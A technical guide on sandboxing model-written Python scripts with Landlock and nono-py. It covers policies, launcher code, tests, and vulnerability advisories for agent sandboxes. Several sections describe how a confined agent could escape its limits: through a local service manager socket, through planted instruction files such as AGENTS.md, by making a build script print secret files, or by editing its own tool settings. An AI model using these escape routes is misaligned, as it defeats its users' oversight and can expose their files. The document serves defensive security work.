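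Other sandboxes divide the list similarly. nsjail-python's *API Reference* documents a Python interface to the Linux sandbox nsjail, with separate helpers for system libraries, the Python installation, `/proc`, a minimal `/dev` and temporary files. Docs.rs' *harn-vm 0.8.58* contains the code of an agent runtime that allows reading, listing and executing in system folders and handles devices separately.

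The help text for the Linux kernel's sample sandbox program, by Salaün, suggests a broader policy that makes `/etc` and `/proc` readable and `/tmp` writable. That is reasonable for the interactive shell in the example, but too permissive for one plotting script. `/etc` contains the machine's configuration, `/proc` can show the command lines of Ana's other programs, and `/tmp` contains their temporary files. The sample also grants access to `/dev/urandom`, which current versions of Python rarely need because they get random numbers through a system call.

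### A restricted child process

The launcher below runs the script in a new process with only the access it needs:

```python
import os, tempfile
from nono_py import AccessMode, CapabilitySet, is_supported, sandboxed_exec

def make_policy(scratch):
    caps = CapabilitySet()
    for path in ("/usr", "/lib", "/lib64"):
        if os.path.exists(path):
            caps.allow_path(path, AccessMode.READ)
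    caps.allow_path("/work/data", AccessMode.READ)
    caps.allow_path("/work/out", AccessMode.READ_WRITE)
    caps.allow_path(scratch, AccessMode.READ_WRITE)
    caps.block_network()
    return caps

def run(script):
    if not is_supported():
        raise SystemExit("No sandbox available, so the script won't run")
    with tempfile.TemporaryDirectory() as scratch:
        return sandboxed_exec(
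            make_policy(scratch),
            ["/usr/bin/python3", "-I", "-B", script],
            cwd="/work/out",
            timeout_secs=60.0,
            env=[("HOME", scratch), ("TMPDIR", scratch),
                 ("PATH", "/usr/bin")],
        )

result = run("/work/data/plot.py")
print(result.exit_code, result.stdout.decode())
```

The script is in `/work/data`, so it can't change its own file. The `-I` option makes Python ignore its own environment variables, Ana's personal package folder and any modules next to the script. The `-B` option stops Python from trying to save compiled modules in folders it can't write to.

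The temporary folder must be both readable and writable, because Python's `tempfile` module opens files for reading and writing. The launcher creates a new folder for each run and deletes it afterwards, so one script can't leave anything there for the next. Matplotlib also keeps its settings and font list in this folder, because `HOME` points there. `/work/out` is readable because some libraries reopen the files they write, for example to add to an archive.

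It is unclear whether nono-py requires the rules for `/usr`, `/lib` and `/lib64`. An example on PyPI grants only `/workspace` and then runs `python`, which is normally installed elsewhere. Docs.rs' *Crate nono*, which documents the underlying Rust library, states that the caller must add all paths, including system paths. It also lets language bindings set their own policies, so nono-py could add some paths itself. Listing the system paths works in both cases. If nono-py adds others, the script can read more than Ana's list shows, and she would need a test to find out.

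According to the Rust example, its system paths are there so that programs can run, but it grants them only in read mode. Read mode therefore seems to include execution, so the script could probably run a program stored in `/work/data`, under the same restrictions.

The check at the start of `run` matters because nono's own example in Docs.rs' *nono 0.11.0* applies the sandbox if the system supports it and otherwise carries on without one. The library's `apply` function, by contrast, returns an error on an unsupported system. Calling `is_supported()` isn't enough by itself, because PyPI gives Linux 5.13 as the minimum, but Landlock can't stop a script from emptying files before Linux 6.2.

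### Restricting the current process

nono-py can also restrict the process that calls it. The same policy takes two more lines:

```python
from nono_py import apply

apply(make_policy(scratch))
exec(script_text, {"__name__": "__main__"})
```

nono's *Runtime Safety for Python AI Agents* recommends `apply` for agents that sandbox themselves and `sandboxed_exec` for programs that start isolated jobs. Self-restriction is slightly faster because it doesn't start a second interpreter, and the script can use modules that are already in memory.

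But the script can also use everything else in memory. The agent runtime probably holds an API key for its model, the text of earlier conversations and perhaps the contents of other files. Landlock controls access to files, so it can't protect a key that Python has already loaded. The script can find the key by following references between objects, as pysandbox's attackers did. Deleting the variable first doesn't reliably help, because Python frees memory without erasing it, and native code can read the process's memory directly. File descriptors that the runtime opened before the restriction also keep working.

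Self-restriction is also awkward for the runtime, because after calling `apply` it can't open its own log or settings unless the policy lets the script open them too.

`sandboxed_exec` runs the script in a new interpreter that has never held the key. The launcher keeps its own access, can run the next script under a different policy, and can stop a script that runs for too long. `os.fork()` doesn't provide the same protection, because the child process starts with a copy of its parent's memory and keeps it until it loads a new program.

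A restricted child process is therefore usually the better choice for code that a model wrote. Self-restriction is more useful when Ana trusts the program but not its input, as with a tool that reads PDF files from strangers. The tool can load its modules, restrict itself and then open the first PDF. If it needs no secrets, its memory holds little for an attacker to steal through a malicious file.

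### Environment variables, descriptors and threads

A new process doesn't share its parent's memory, but it can inherit environment variables, which may contain passwords. According to PyPI, `sandboxed_exec` passes on none of them by default. The launcher can use `env` to pass specific variables. Copying all of them requires `inherit_env=True`, which Ana should avoid. nono-py also rejects variables whose names start with `LD_` or `DYLD_`, because these can make the system load an extra library into a program before it starts.

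Environment variables are settings that the script can change, so they can't enforce a restriction. Corgea's *nono-py has proxy-only network fallback bypass on older Linux kernels* describes a case where nono-py relied on them to force a child's network traffic through a proxy, a program that checks each destination. On kernels older than Linux 6.7, nono-py set the variables that point programs to the proxy but didn't block direct connections, so a child could remove the variables and connect to anything. Similarly, setting `HOME` to the temporary folder stops well-behaved libraries from looking in `/home/ana`, but the script can still open files there unless the kernel's rules block it.

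File descriptors need less work in Python than in C. *PEP 446*, a design document for Python 3.4, calls descriptors that leak into child processes a major security vulnerability. Since that version, the descriptors that Python creates close automatically when a process loads a new program. Libraries written in C can still open files without this protection, so some sandboxes close all descriptors except standard input, output and error. *landstrip 0.6.3* (Sakkinen, 2026) does this just before starting the command by closing every descriptor numbered 3 or higher.

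The script can also gain access through its three standard descriptors. If Ana redirects the script's output to a file outside `/work/out`, the script can write to that file. The sandbox launcher sbrun refuses such redirections by default, according to its PyPI page. nono-py's `sandboxed_exec` instead captures the output and error text for the launcher. Ana should treat this text as untrusted, especially if she passes it back to the model.

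Threads are a problem mainly for self-restriction, because before Linux 7.0 Landlock could restrict only the thread that asked for it. NumPy often starts several threads as soon as a program imports it, and Python's `threading.active_count()` doesn't include them. On Linux, `/proc/self/task` has one entry for every thread, so a program can check it before calling `apply`:

```python
if len(os.listdir("/proc/self/task")) != 1:
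    raise SystemExit("Other threads are already running")
```

A restricted child doesn't need this check, because it has a single thread when it starts.

### Eight operations under the policy

With the launcher above, the script should get these results on Linux:

| Operation | Expected result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| read `/work/data/march.csv` | works | the policy grants reading there |
| overwrite `/work/data/march.csv` | `PermissionError` | the policy grants only reading there |
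| create `/work/out/plot.png` | works | the policy grants writing there |
| read `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519` | `PermissionError` | no rule covers the file |
| list `/home/ana/.ssh` | `PermissionError` | no rule covers the folder |
| read the key's size and date with `os.stat` | works | Landlock doesn't restrict `stat` |
| run `/usr/bin/ls /home/ana` | `ls` starts, then reports "Permission denied" | programs in `/usr` may run, but inherit the restrictions |
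| import NumPy, which contains native code | works | the native library is in a readable folder |

Only the `os.stat` result exposes something Ana might want to hide. On macOS, this result depends on the Seatbelt profile that nono generates, so she would need to test it there separately.

The script could write its own native library to `/work/out` and load it. This would not give it access to any more files, because the kernel's rules also apply to native code.

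Granting all of `/usr` also lets the script run any program installed there, including compilers and download tools, but those programs can't open Ana's files either. She could grant just Python's own folders and the shared libraries, but that list would be longer and break more often when she updates her system. The broader rule is reasonable as long as nobody keeps secrets under `/usr`. `/usr/local` is worth checking because administrators sometimes put scripts containing passwords there.

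### Testing the policy before use

Ana can check the list itself without starting a sandbox. nono-py's `QueryContext` takes a set of rules and reports whether they would allow a given access:

```python
from nono_py import QueryContext

query = QueryContext(make_policy("/tmp"))
answer = query.query_path("/etc/passwd", AccessMode.READ)
print(answer["status"], answer["reason"])
```

nono gives "denied" as the result for a similar query. This catches a wrong folder quickly, but it tests only nono's reading of the rules. It can't detect an old kernel, a leaked descriptor or an action that Landlock doesn't cover.

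According to the documentation for nono's Go binding, nono replaces symbolic links in rules with the real path. On macOS, a rule for a temporary folder in `/var` therefore becomes a rule for the same folder under `/private/var`, and a query about the original path may report that no rule covers it. The Go binding also returns an error when a rule names a path that doesn't exist, which helps catch typos.

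The more important test runs inside the sandbox and tries to break the rules. Ana first creates a harmless file, `secret.txt`, in a new folder in her home directory. She then saves this script as `/work/data/check.py`:

```python
import os

def attempt(action):
    try:
        action()
        return "allowed"
    except PermissionError:
        return "refused"

decoy = "/home/ana/sandbox-test"
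print([
    attempt(lambda: open("/work/data/march.csv").close()),
    attempt(lambda: open("/etc/hostname").close()),
    attempt(lambda: open(decoy + "/secret.txt").close()),
    attempt(lambda: os.listdir(decoy)),
    attempt(lambda: os.truncate(decoy + "/secret.txt", 0)),
])
```

When she starts it with `run("/work/data/check.py")`, it should print "allowed" once and "refused" four times. The attempt on `/etc/hostname` shows whether nono-py has granted system paths that aren't on her list. `is_supported()` accepts kernels older than Linux 6.2, but the test fails on them because the attempt to empty `secret.txt` isn't refused.

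Ana should also run the script once without the sandbox, where it should print "allowed" five times. Otherwise, she can't tell whether a refusal came from the sandbox or from ordinary file permissions. The script catches only `PermissionError`, so if she misspells the name of the test folder, it stops with a different error instead of counting the missing file as a success.

The script can also check for leaked descriptors by calling `os.fstat` on each number from 3 to about 1,000. Every call should fail. Ana should repeat the tests after updating the kernel, Python or nono-py. The tests finish quickly, so the launcher could also run them at the start of each session and stop if any result is wrong.

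If the real script then fails because a path is missing, Ana can look for it with `strace`, a Linux tool that lists the files a program tries to open. It is safest to trace a short script that she writes herself with the same imports, since running the agent's script without a sandbox would give untrusted code the access that the sandbox is meant to block.

### Misspelled restrictions

nono-py can also load a policy from JSON, a text format made up of named fields. This makes policies easier to review and share. It also offers built-in groups, such as `python_runtime`, which expand to the right paths for each system. Ana could use that group in place of her own list of system folders, after printing its definition with `embedded_policy_json()` to see what it grants.

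Before version 0.10.1, however, a typing mistake in such a file could remove a restriction without any warning. GitLab's *GHSA-m8j6-rc5x-wv36* (2026), a security advisory dated June 26, reports that nono-py accepted fields it didn't recognise and ignored them, so misspelled or unsupported restrictions had no effect. When a policy listed permitted internet domains, nono-py also didn't force a child process's traffic through the proxy, so the process could connect elsewhere. The advisory rates the severity as medium (5.2 out of 10). Corgea's *nono-py's policy JSON accepts unknown security fields* describes the impact as broader network access than the policy's author intended.

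The same kind of fault could just as easily expose files. Suppose a sandbox uses this invented policy format, and Ana wants to keep the payroll folder private:

```json
{
  "allow_read": ["/work"],
  "deny_raed": ["/work/payroll"]
}
```

The program that loads the policy finds no `deny_read` field, so it treats Ana's deny list as empty. The script can then read the payroll files. The plot appears as usual, so she has no reason to look at the policy again. If she had misspelled `allow_read` instead, the script would have failed immediately and she would have found the mistake. Ignoring unknown fields is therefore most dangerous for restrictions, because misspelling one causes no visible problem.

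A program that loads a policy should reject anything it doesn't recognise:

```python
import json

KNOWN = {"allow_read", "allow_write", "deny_read"}

def load(text):
    policy = json.loads(text)
    unknown = policy.keys() - KNOWN
    if unknown:
        raise ValueError(f"Unknown policy fields: {sorted(unknown)}")
    return policy
```

A complete version would also check each value's type and reject duplicate fields, because Python's `json` module silently keeps only the last duplicate.

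A policy loader should reject unknown fields, because an older copy of the sandbox can't enforce a new restriction and would otherwise run the script without it. This means that adding a field to a shared policy breaks every older copy. Many other file formats ignore unknown fields on purpose, so that an old program can read a newer file. A version number in the policy file lets the sandbox report that it needs an update.

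According to Salaün, the kernel returns an error if a program tries to use Landlock to restrict an action that the kernel doesn't recognize. But the rules in version 12 that permit particular root privileges may name privileges that the kernel doesn't recognize yet, and the kernel ignores those names. This is safe because ignoring a permission leaves the sandbox at least as strict as its author intended.

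An empty allow list should allow nothing, and a developer who wants to allow everything should have to write that explicitly. GitLab's *GHSA-9j7f-3r4p-pwh6* (2026) reports that nono's proxy treated an empty list of permitted hosts as permission to reach almost any host. A developer who listed no hosts could reasonably have expected the proxy to block them all.

Updating to version 0.10.1 fixes the misspelling fault, but Snyk's *nono-py* lists another medium-severity vulnerability in that version. It lists none in 0.11.0, released on June 29, 2026, so that version is a better minimum. The newest release in Snyk's list is 0.15.0, from August, and according to nono's README, interfaces may still change before version 1.0. PyPI and nono's own site already show different arguments for `SnapshotManager`, which saves copies of files so that a developer can undo a script's changes. Ana should pin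 the version her launcher uses and rerun her tests before moving to a newer one.

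## Attacks on the path check: links, renames, mounts and races

Even a complete policy with no typos can fail, because several paths can lead to the same file, and any of them may later lead to a different one. Attacks on the path check exploit this to reach a forbidden file through a path the policy allows.

### Why comparing text fails

The simplest check looks at how the path begins:

```python
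def allowed(path):
    return path.startswith("/work/data")
```

Its answers are wrong in both directions:

| Path | Check | What the path leads to |
|---|---|---|
| `/work/data/march.csv` | passes | the sales figures |
| `/work/data-private/pay.csv` | passes | a file in a neighbouring folder |
| `/work/data/../private/pay.csv` | passes | a file outside the folder |
| `/work/data/latest.csv`, a symbolic link | passes | whatever file the link names |
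| `/srv/sales/march.csv`, where `/srv/sales` is a second mount of `/work/data` | fails | the sales figures |

A better check resolves the path by following every link and `..` to the file's real location, then compares whole folder names. The result is correct at the moment of the check, but another process can change a link or folder before the program opens the file, which is a check-to-use race. Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* calls this method "inherently racy" and notes that Node.js has no safe alternative unless a developer adds native code.

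Landlock attaches its rules to inodes, the kernel's records of files and directories regardless of their names, instead of comparing text. The kernel uses the descriptor in each rule to find the folder's inode. When the script later opens a file, the kernel follows the path itself, then walks up from the file it reached through the parent directories, looking for inodes with rules. Salaün explains that absolute paths would not have worked because processes in different mount namespaces can see different files at the same path. Storing the rules on disk with the files wouldn't have worked either, since some files are read-only, belong to root or come from a network server.

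### ".." sequences

Under Landlock, a script can't use `..` to gain access to files outside a permitted folder, because the check starts from the file or folder the path resolves to.

Capsicum's task is harder because it confines the lookup. Watson and Anderson found that a rename could defeat their first check on `..`. In *Connecting the Dot-Dots*, they tested possible fixes with SPIN, a tool that tries every order in which the steps of concurrent programs can occur. Banning `..` worked, but it broke existing software such as the Apache web server, whose configuration folder contains links that begin with `../`. They also found nearly identical flaws in at least one other sandbox. They attribute the difficulty to paths being "ephemeral traversal instructions", which the system follows one step at a time while the directories may be changing.

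Programs that check paths in their own code still have this problem. On Linux, they can use `openat2` to make the kernel enforce the boundary during the lookup.

### Symbolic links

A script that can write to a folder might create a symbolic link there that points to the SSH key. A check that considers only the link's location would let the script open the key. Landlock checks the file that the link points to, so the script can't open the key.

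But the link remains in the folder, and an unconfined program may follow it later. If Ana's backup program or the agent runtime copies everything in `results` to a shared folder, it could copy the key too, which would make it a confused deputy. NanoClaw, an agent program that confines its agents in containers, had this flaw before version 2.1.17. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-56692*, the trusted program outside the container checked only the names of the files an agent attached, then copied them with a function that follows links. A confined agent could therefore obtain files that only the host program could read.

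Landlock has a separate right for creating symbolic links, `MAKE_SYM`, and Ana's C launcher doesn't grant it. Programs that collect a script's output should also refuse symbolic links when they open each file. Python's `os.O_NOFOLLOW` flag refuses a link in the last part of the path, and the `openat2` system call can refuse links anywhere in it.

Dangling links, whose targets don't exist, need special handling because a check that tries to resolve the target finds nothing. GitHub's *GHSA-qcc4-p59m-p54m*, a maintainers' advisory for an agent program distributed through npm, describes a workspace check that could accept dangling links. The program's file-writing tools, including the one that applies patches, could then write outside the workspace. Version 2026.2.26 fixes this by resolving the part of the target path that exists and refusing the write if the result is outside the workspace.

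### Hard links and renames

A hard link gives an existing file a second name, possibly in another directory. Unlike a symbolic link, it points directly to the inode, so neither name is marked as the original. A rename replaces one name with another. Either operation could put a file under a rule that allows more access, and Landlock applies the same test to both.

For each layer *i*, let *Sᵢ* be the rights the layer grants on the file in its current place, and *Dᵢ* the rights it would grant in the new place. Both sets include any rights from a rule on the file itself. The kernel allows the move or link only if

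*Dᵢ* ⊆ *Sᵢ* for every layer *i*

Suppose a single layer grants `REFER` and the rights to create and remove files on three folders, along with different rights on the files inside:

- `drafts`: {read, write}
- `archive`: {read}
- `tools`: {read, execute}

| Move | *S* | *D* | Right gained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `drafts` to `archive` | {read, write} | {read} | none | allowed |
| `archive` to `drafts` | {read} | {read, write} | write | refused |
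| `drafts` to `tools` | {read, write} | {read, execute} | execute | refused |
| `tools` to `drafts` | {read, execute} | {read, write} | write | refused |

Without the rule, the third move, from `drafts` to `tools`, would let the script run a program it had written, which this policy forbids. The kernel refuses moves between these two folders in both directions because each grants a right that the other lacks.

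A program may respond to a refusal by copying the file instead. Copying from `archive` to `drafts` gives the script a file it can edit, but the original stays unchanged unless the script deletes it. Copying from `drafts` to `tools` fails because the script can't write file contents there.

Salaün calls a folder such as `archive` a sinkhole because files can move in but not out. Programs that save a file by writing it in one folder and moving it to another are likely to run into this restriction. Giving both folders the same rights avoids it.

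The rule doesn't cover hard links that already exist or that an unconfined program creates. If Ana's tax return has a second name in `/work/data`, the script can read it there. Write access is riskier. Some package managers save disk space by hard-linking package files from a shared cache into each project, so a script that edits a package in one project could change the code that her other projects run. Ana can list files with more than one name before she grants access to a folder:

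```
find /work/data /work/out -type f -links +1
```

Renames are a different problem on macOS because Seatbelt identifies files by path. If a profile denies reading a private folder inside a writable one, renaming the private folder could let the code read its files under the new path. The profile should therefore also block moving or renaming the private folder and any writable folders above it.

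### Bind mounts and overlay filesystems

Mounting a private folder beneath a permitted one would have the same effect as moving it there, so Landlock refuses all mount changes by a process with file restrictions. It still allows `chroot`, which changes the directory that a process treats as the root and requires administrator privileges. Salaün considers this safe because it only narrows the set of files the process can see. A domain with only network restrictions can still change mounts, which is one more reason to check that a launcher's file rules took effect.

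Mounts that exist before the script starts can still make a policy broader than it looks. Suppose an administrator has made `/home/ana/sales` available at `/srv/shared` with a bind mount. Landlock handles the possible rules like this:

| Rule on | Covers `/home/ana/sales/march.csv` | Covers `/srv/shared/march.csv` |
|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/sales` | yes | yes |
| `/home/ana` | yes | no |
| `/srv` | no | yes |

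The first rule works at both paths because the two folders have the same inode. Whether the other rules apply depends on which directories the kernel checks as it moves up the directory tree. A rule on `/srv` could therefore expose sales figures that Ana never meant to include. She should use the Linux command `findmnt`, which lists mounts, to look for any beneath the folders she grants.

OverlayFS, which Docker commonly uses, combines a lower set of files with an upper folder that stores changes, and shows the result as a third, merged tree. Landlock treats all three as separate. If Ana grants access to the merged tree, the script can read a payroll file there even though her policy doesn't mention the lower folder that stores it. Granting access to only the lower folder is a safer mistake, because the merged tree stays closed and the script fails. A launcher inside a container should grant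 paths as they appear in the container.

OverlayFS can't change its lower folder, so it records a deletion by placing a marker called a whiteout in the upper one. Until recently, an unusual kind of rename could create a whiteout even where a Landlock policy denied the creation of every type of file. Noack's patch, which Salaün (2026) discussed in *[PATCH v4 2/5] landlock*, requires the right to create ordinary files for such a rename. Salaün included the patch in Linux 7.3. The flaw let a script add a directory entry but not read anyone's data.

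### When the rule for moves failed

A more serious flaw arose when a folder was moved out of a bind mount. Suppose an administrator bind-mounts `/srv/projects` at `/work/projects`, a program opens the folder `plots` there, and somebody then moves `plots` out of `/srv/projects`. The folder is now disconnected, meaning that no path under `/work/projects` leads to it any more, but the program's descriptor still works.

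Normally, Landlock's walk reaches the top of the mount and continues upward from the mount point, here `/work`. From a disconnected folder, the walk never reached the top of the mount. As Salaün (2025) explains in *[PATCH v4 1/4] landlock*, the kernel followed the source's directories to the root of that filesystem and stopped. It missed any rights granted on the `/work` side and counted rights from directories that the mount normally hides.

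The rule for moves works only if the kernel computes both sets correctly. If *D* lacks a right that the file will have, or *S* contains one that it doesn't have, *D* ⊆ *S* can hold even though access to the file increases. A confined process could therefore widen its rights by moving or linking files. To create a disconnected folder itself, the process needed permission to create, remove and move files in the source of the bind mount, and to read files through the mount. The script under Ana's C launcher couldn't have done this, because the launcher doesn't grant `REFER`.

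The kernel now counts the rights from both sets of directories. Salaün acknowledges that this may look more permissive for disconnected files, but argues that it makes the comparison before a move more reliable.

Tingmao Wang reported the problem, which Landlock's documentation lists as erratum 3. The fix went into Linux 6.19 through Salaün's *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v6.19-rc1* (2025). The public vulnerability record is OSV's *CVE-2025-68736* (2025). The developers also added tests for disconnected folders. Landlock's tests already ran 92% of its code before the fix, which is high for security software, but running a line of code doesn't test it with every arrangement of mounts and moves.

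Older kernels received the correction later. It reached the 6.12 series in April 2026, and Lan (2026), in *[PATCH 6.6.y] landlock*, proposed a version for the 6.6 series in June. A program can ask the kernel which errata it has fixed, though Salaün advises most programs not to. A launcher that does check can safely respond by withholding `REFER`, which makes the sandbox stricter:

```c
int errata = landlock_create_ruleset(NULL, 0,
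                                     LANDLOCK_CREATE_RULESET_ERRATA);
if (errata < 0 || !(errata & (1 << 2)))    /* bit 2 is erratum 3 */
    allowed_access &= ~LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_REFER;
```

`allowed_access` here holds the rights the launcher is about to grant on a folder. On an unpatched kernel, the script then can't move files between directories.

### Races while setting up the policy

Landlock attaches its rules to inodes, but the launcher must first find those inodes from the paths in the policy. It may resolve `/work/out` when it reads the policy but not open the resulting path until it applies the sandbox. If another process replaces the folder with a link to `/home/ana` in between, the launcher grants access to Ana's home directory. nono's documentation lists a small remaining window of this kind between resolving a path and applying the rules.

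Paths that don't exist yet widen the window between the check and the use. A function in nono resolves the longest part of the path that exists and appends the rest as text. It can't check the missing part, which someone could later create as a link.

A launcher can close the window in the same way as a supervisor, by opening the folder first and then checking what it opened:

```python
path = "/work/out"
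fd = os.open(path, os.O_PATH | os.O_DIRECTORY | os.O_CLOEXEC)
if os.readlink(f"/proc/self/fd/{fd}") != path:
    raise SystemExit("The output folder leads somewhere else")
```

On Linux, the descriptor's entry in `/proc/self/fd` gives the folder's current path. If that path matches the expected one, the launcher passes the same descriptor to `landlock_add_rule`. Opening the path again to add the rule would bring the race back.

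The script can't interfere the first time because it hasn't started, but an earlier script could if it left a process running or planted a link. If Ana's policy grants `/work/out/plots` as a separate folder, a script that can write to `/work/out` could replace `plots` with a link. The next launch would follow that link, so the attack wouldn't depend on a race. Ana should grant only folders whose parent directories no script can change. `/work/out` meets this condition as long as no script can write to `/work`.

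### When the model chooses the folder

In 2025, Codex had a flaw that could make it treat a working directory generated by the model as the root of the writable area, according to OSV's *GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw* (2025), which reproduces OpenAI's advisory. That directory could be outside the folder where the user had started the session, so even without a race or a link, the sandbox could permit writes wherever the user's own permissions allowed them. The block on network access still worked. NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* lists versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 as affected and rates the severity 8.6 out of 10.

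Codex 0.39.0 and version 0.4.12 of its code editor extension fixed the flaw. Codex now resolves the boundary and bases it on the folder where the user started the session. Checking the model's directory for `..` and links would not have been enough, because an ordinary path could still name the wrong folder.

OSV's *CVE-2025-55345* (2025) describes a separate Codex flaw, in which a malicious project could use symbolic links to make Codex overwrite files outside the workspace. Here Codex mishandled links, whereas the working-directory flaw let untrusted output set the policy.

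In Ana's nono-py launcher, `make_policy` contains the permitted folders, and the `cwd` argument only sets where the script starts. If she later lets the agent choose a working directory for each script, the folders in `make_policy` should stay the same.

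## Escapes through other programs, the network and the kernel

Even if Ana's file rules are complete and the kernel applies them correctly, the script can still get a program outside the sandbox to open files she didn't list, leave behind a file that such a program will run, or send out data it is allowed to read. It can also attack the kernel.

### Local services that act for the script

Ana's Linux desktop runs many background programs under her user ID. One stores passwords, another shows notifications, and a service manager starts and stops programs on request. Other programs usually contact these services through Unix sockets, which only connect programs on the same machine.

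A service often checks only the user ID of the process that connects. The script has Ana's user ID, so the service manager may accept its request and start a program for it. That program is a child of the service manager, not of the script, so it has no Landlock domain and can open Ana's SSH key. The service manager has become a confused deputy, but Landlock has worked as designed, because the confined process never opened a forbidden file.

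nono had this weakness on Linux. According to OSV's *GHSA-27vp-2mmc-vmh3* (2026), its policies let confined programs connect to Unix sockets, including the one that leads to the user's service manager. An agent could use this to start a program with no file or network restrictions. The flaw gave no access beyond the user's own account, but the sandbox exists precisely to keep an agent from using all of that account's access. OSV's *CVE-2026-47128* (2026) lists every version before 0.55.0 as affected.

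The published severity score of 6.1 out of 10 (medium) seems too low. It is based on a high impact on data integrity and no impact on secrecy, although a program outside the sandbox can read everything the user can. Rating the impact on secrecy as high too would raise the score to 7.3, which is in the "high" range.

OSV traces the flaw to nono's command-line program and its bundled profiles. Developers who use nono's library supply their own policies, so they have to close the same gap themselves.

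Linux has two main kinds of Unix socket, and Landlock restricts them separately:

| | Abstract socket | Named socket |
|---|---|---|
| How programs find it | by a name that only the kernel stores | by a path in the file system |
| Landlock version | 6 (Linux 6.12) | 9 (Linux 7.1) |
| How a launcher restricts it | a flag in the ruleset's `scoped` field | the file right `RESOLVE_UNIX` |
| What the script can still connect to | sockets created in its own domain or a nested one | the same, plus sockets that a path rule permits |

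Before version 9, Landlock's path rules didn't cover connections to named sockets even though these have paths, because connecting to a socket doesn't open it as a file. Ana's C launcher handles every file right, so on Linux 7.1 or later it already blocks them. Abstract sockets need another field in the ruleset:

```c
struct landlock_ruleset_attr attr = {
    .handled_access_fs = ALL_FS,
    .scoped = LANDLOCK_SCOPE_ABSTRACT_UNIX_SOCKET |
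              LANDLOCK_SCOPE_SIGNAL,
};
```

The second flag stops the script from sending signals to programs outside its domain, such as a signal that would close Ana's text editor. Python's `multiprocessing` module still works, because the sockets it creates belong to the script's own domain.

Landlock allows no exceptions for abstract sockets. A patch by Noack, which Salaün (2026) reviewed in *[PATCH v6 3/9] landlock*, lets a path rule permit a particular named socket. nono's fix also treats the two kinds of socket differently. NewReleases' *github always-further/nono v0.55.0* lists limits on abstract sockets and signals, and an allow list for named sockets.

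Exceptions can undo the protection. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that access to Docker's socket effectively gives access to the whole host, because Docker can start a container with any host folder mounted in it. A rule that permits every socket in a system folder is almost as dangerous. If the script needs a database, Ana should permit only the database's socket and give the script a database account with few rights.

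On older kernels, a seccomp filter can stop the script from creating Unix sockets, because the type of socket is a plain number that the filter can read. The filter also breaks programs that use Unix sockets internally. Claude Code has an optional filter that works this way. According to Anthropic, this filter also matters on WSL2, where Linux commands start Windows programs through a Unix socket. A mount namespace can leave named sockets out of the script's directory tree. Mounting their folder read-only doesn't stop the script from connecting to them, because connecting to a socket writes nothing to the disk.

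macOS programs mostly contact services through a different system, called Mach messages. Seatbelt has separate rules for these, and under `(deny default)` a script can contact only the services that the profile or Apple's imported rules allow.

None of these rules closes a connection that was already open when the restriction began. Landlock's socket rules also don't cover services that listen on a network port, as a database or notebook server on Ana's laptop may, so those services need network restrictions. Ana can test her setup by running a harmless program outside the sandbox that listens on one socket of each kind, and checking that the confined script can't connect to any of them.

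### Files that other programs trust later

The files that a script leaves behind can also defeat its restrictions, because an unconfined program that runs them or follows their instructions does so with its own access. Many ordinary files can have this effect:

| File the script writes | What uses it later |
|---|---|
| a Python module | another script that imports modules from the same folder |
| a build script or test settings | the build tool or test runner |
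| a Git hook or project settings | Git or a code editor |
| a shell startup file | the next terminal that Ana opens |
| a pickle file, which stores Python objects and can run code when loaded | a script that loads saved results |
| instructions for agents | the next agent session in that folder |

The last kind of file contains no code. Coding agents automatically load instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) treats these files as untrusted, along with skill files and comments in source code. It also notes that similar rule files are a known way to plant backdoors through code editors. If a confined script edits an instruction file, the next agent to load it may follow the new instructions with more access than the script had.

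A build script can also reveal files that the agent may not read. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) examines a research program with some secret source files. The compiler has to read them, but the agent may see only the compiled code and the compiler's messages. An agent that can edit the build script or choose its options can make the build print a secret file. The paper found that none of the mechanisms it tested covered this route, so the build files have to be trusted. Someone other than the agent should control those files, and the agent should be able to request only a fixed build.

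Claude Code's `excludedCommands`, which run outside its sandbox, carry a similar risk. Anthropic warns that if an entry covers an interpreter or a tool that follows instructions in a project file, Claude can write that file and then run it with the user's full access. The setting is safest for commands whose behavior doesn't depend on anything the agent can edit.

**Protected folders**, like those in Codex and Claude Code, are the easiest defence. They stop well-known cases without interrupting ordinary work. However, the protected paths form a deny list, which may omit a new tool's settings file. The list also cannot include the project's source code, because a coding agent has to edit it, even though Ana will later run it.

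**A separate output directory** works better for jobs that produce data. Ana's script writes only to `/work/out`, which is outside her projects and isn't searched by any program for modules or commands. Her launcher can keep only `plot.png` and `totals.csv` and delete everything else. She should still open these files with care, because a malformed image could exploit a bug in the viewer, and a spreadsheet program may treat text in a CSV file as a formula. She should also avoid pickle files from untrusted code, because checking a file's name doesn't make its contents safe to load.

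**Review before merging** suits changes to source code. Ark, the research prototype in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), copies the project to a temporary folder and works only there. It checks the structure of each patch the model writes, shows the patch to the user, and applies it only after approval. Sandlock's captured writes let the user review any program's changes in a similar way before they reach the original files.

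Ana should stop every process in the sandbox before she reviews the copy, or the script could change a file after she has read it. She should also run the project's tests inside the sandbox, since test files are code too. Ark's tools check that paths stay inside the temporary folder, but those checks can't restrict a test program once it is running. Opening the copy in a code editor can also be risky if the editor acts on project settings, so reading a plain list of changes is safer.

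Review can still miss a harmful line in a large patch, so Ana should also run the merged code under file restrictions where possible. A program that only plots sales figures still doesn't need her SSH key after the review.

### Data that the script may read and then send out

Path rules control which files a process can open, not what it does with their contents. Ana's script has to read the sales figures to plot them, so a malicious package in the script could send them to a stranger without breaking any file rule.

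Network limits close this route, but they depend on the file limits, and the file limits depend on them:

| | Network open | Network blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All of Ana's files open | the script can read the SSH key and send it out | the script can change a startup file, and the next terminal runs its code with network access |
| Files restricted | the script can send out the sales figures | data can leave only through the script's output and the files it writes |

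Anthropic gives the same two reasons for requiring both limits, but Claude Code has a setting that turns off file restrictions while keeping the network ones. According to Anthropic, a command could then edit Claude Code's own settings or a program that later commands run, and so widen its access on the next run. A project's settings file can't turn off the file restrictions, so a downloaded project can't use one to do this without the user's knowledge.

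#### Blocking all connections

A plotting script is safest with no network access. Ana's nono-py launcher requests this with `block_network()`. Corgea reports that this call blocked ordinary TCP connections even on Linux 6.1, where nono-py's proxy option failed. Ana should test other kinds of traffic herself.

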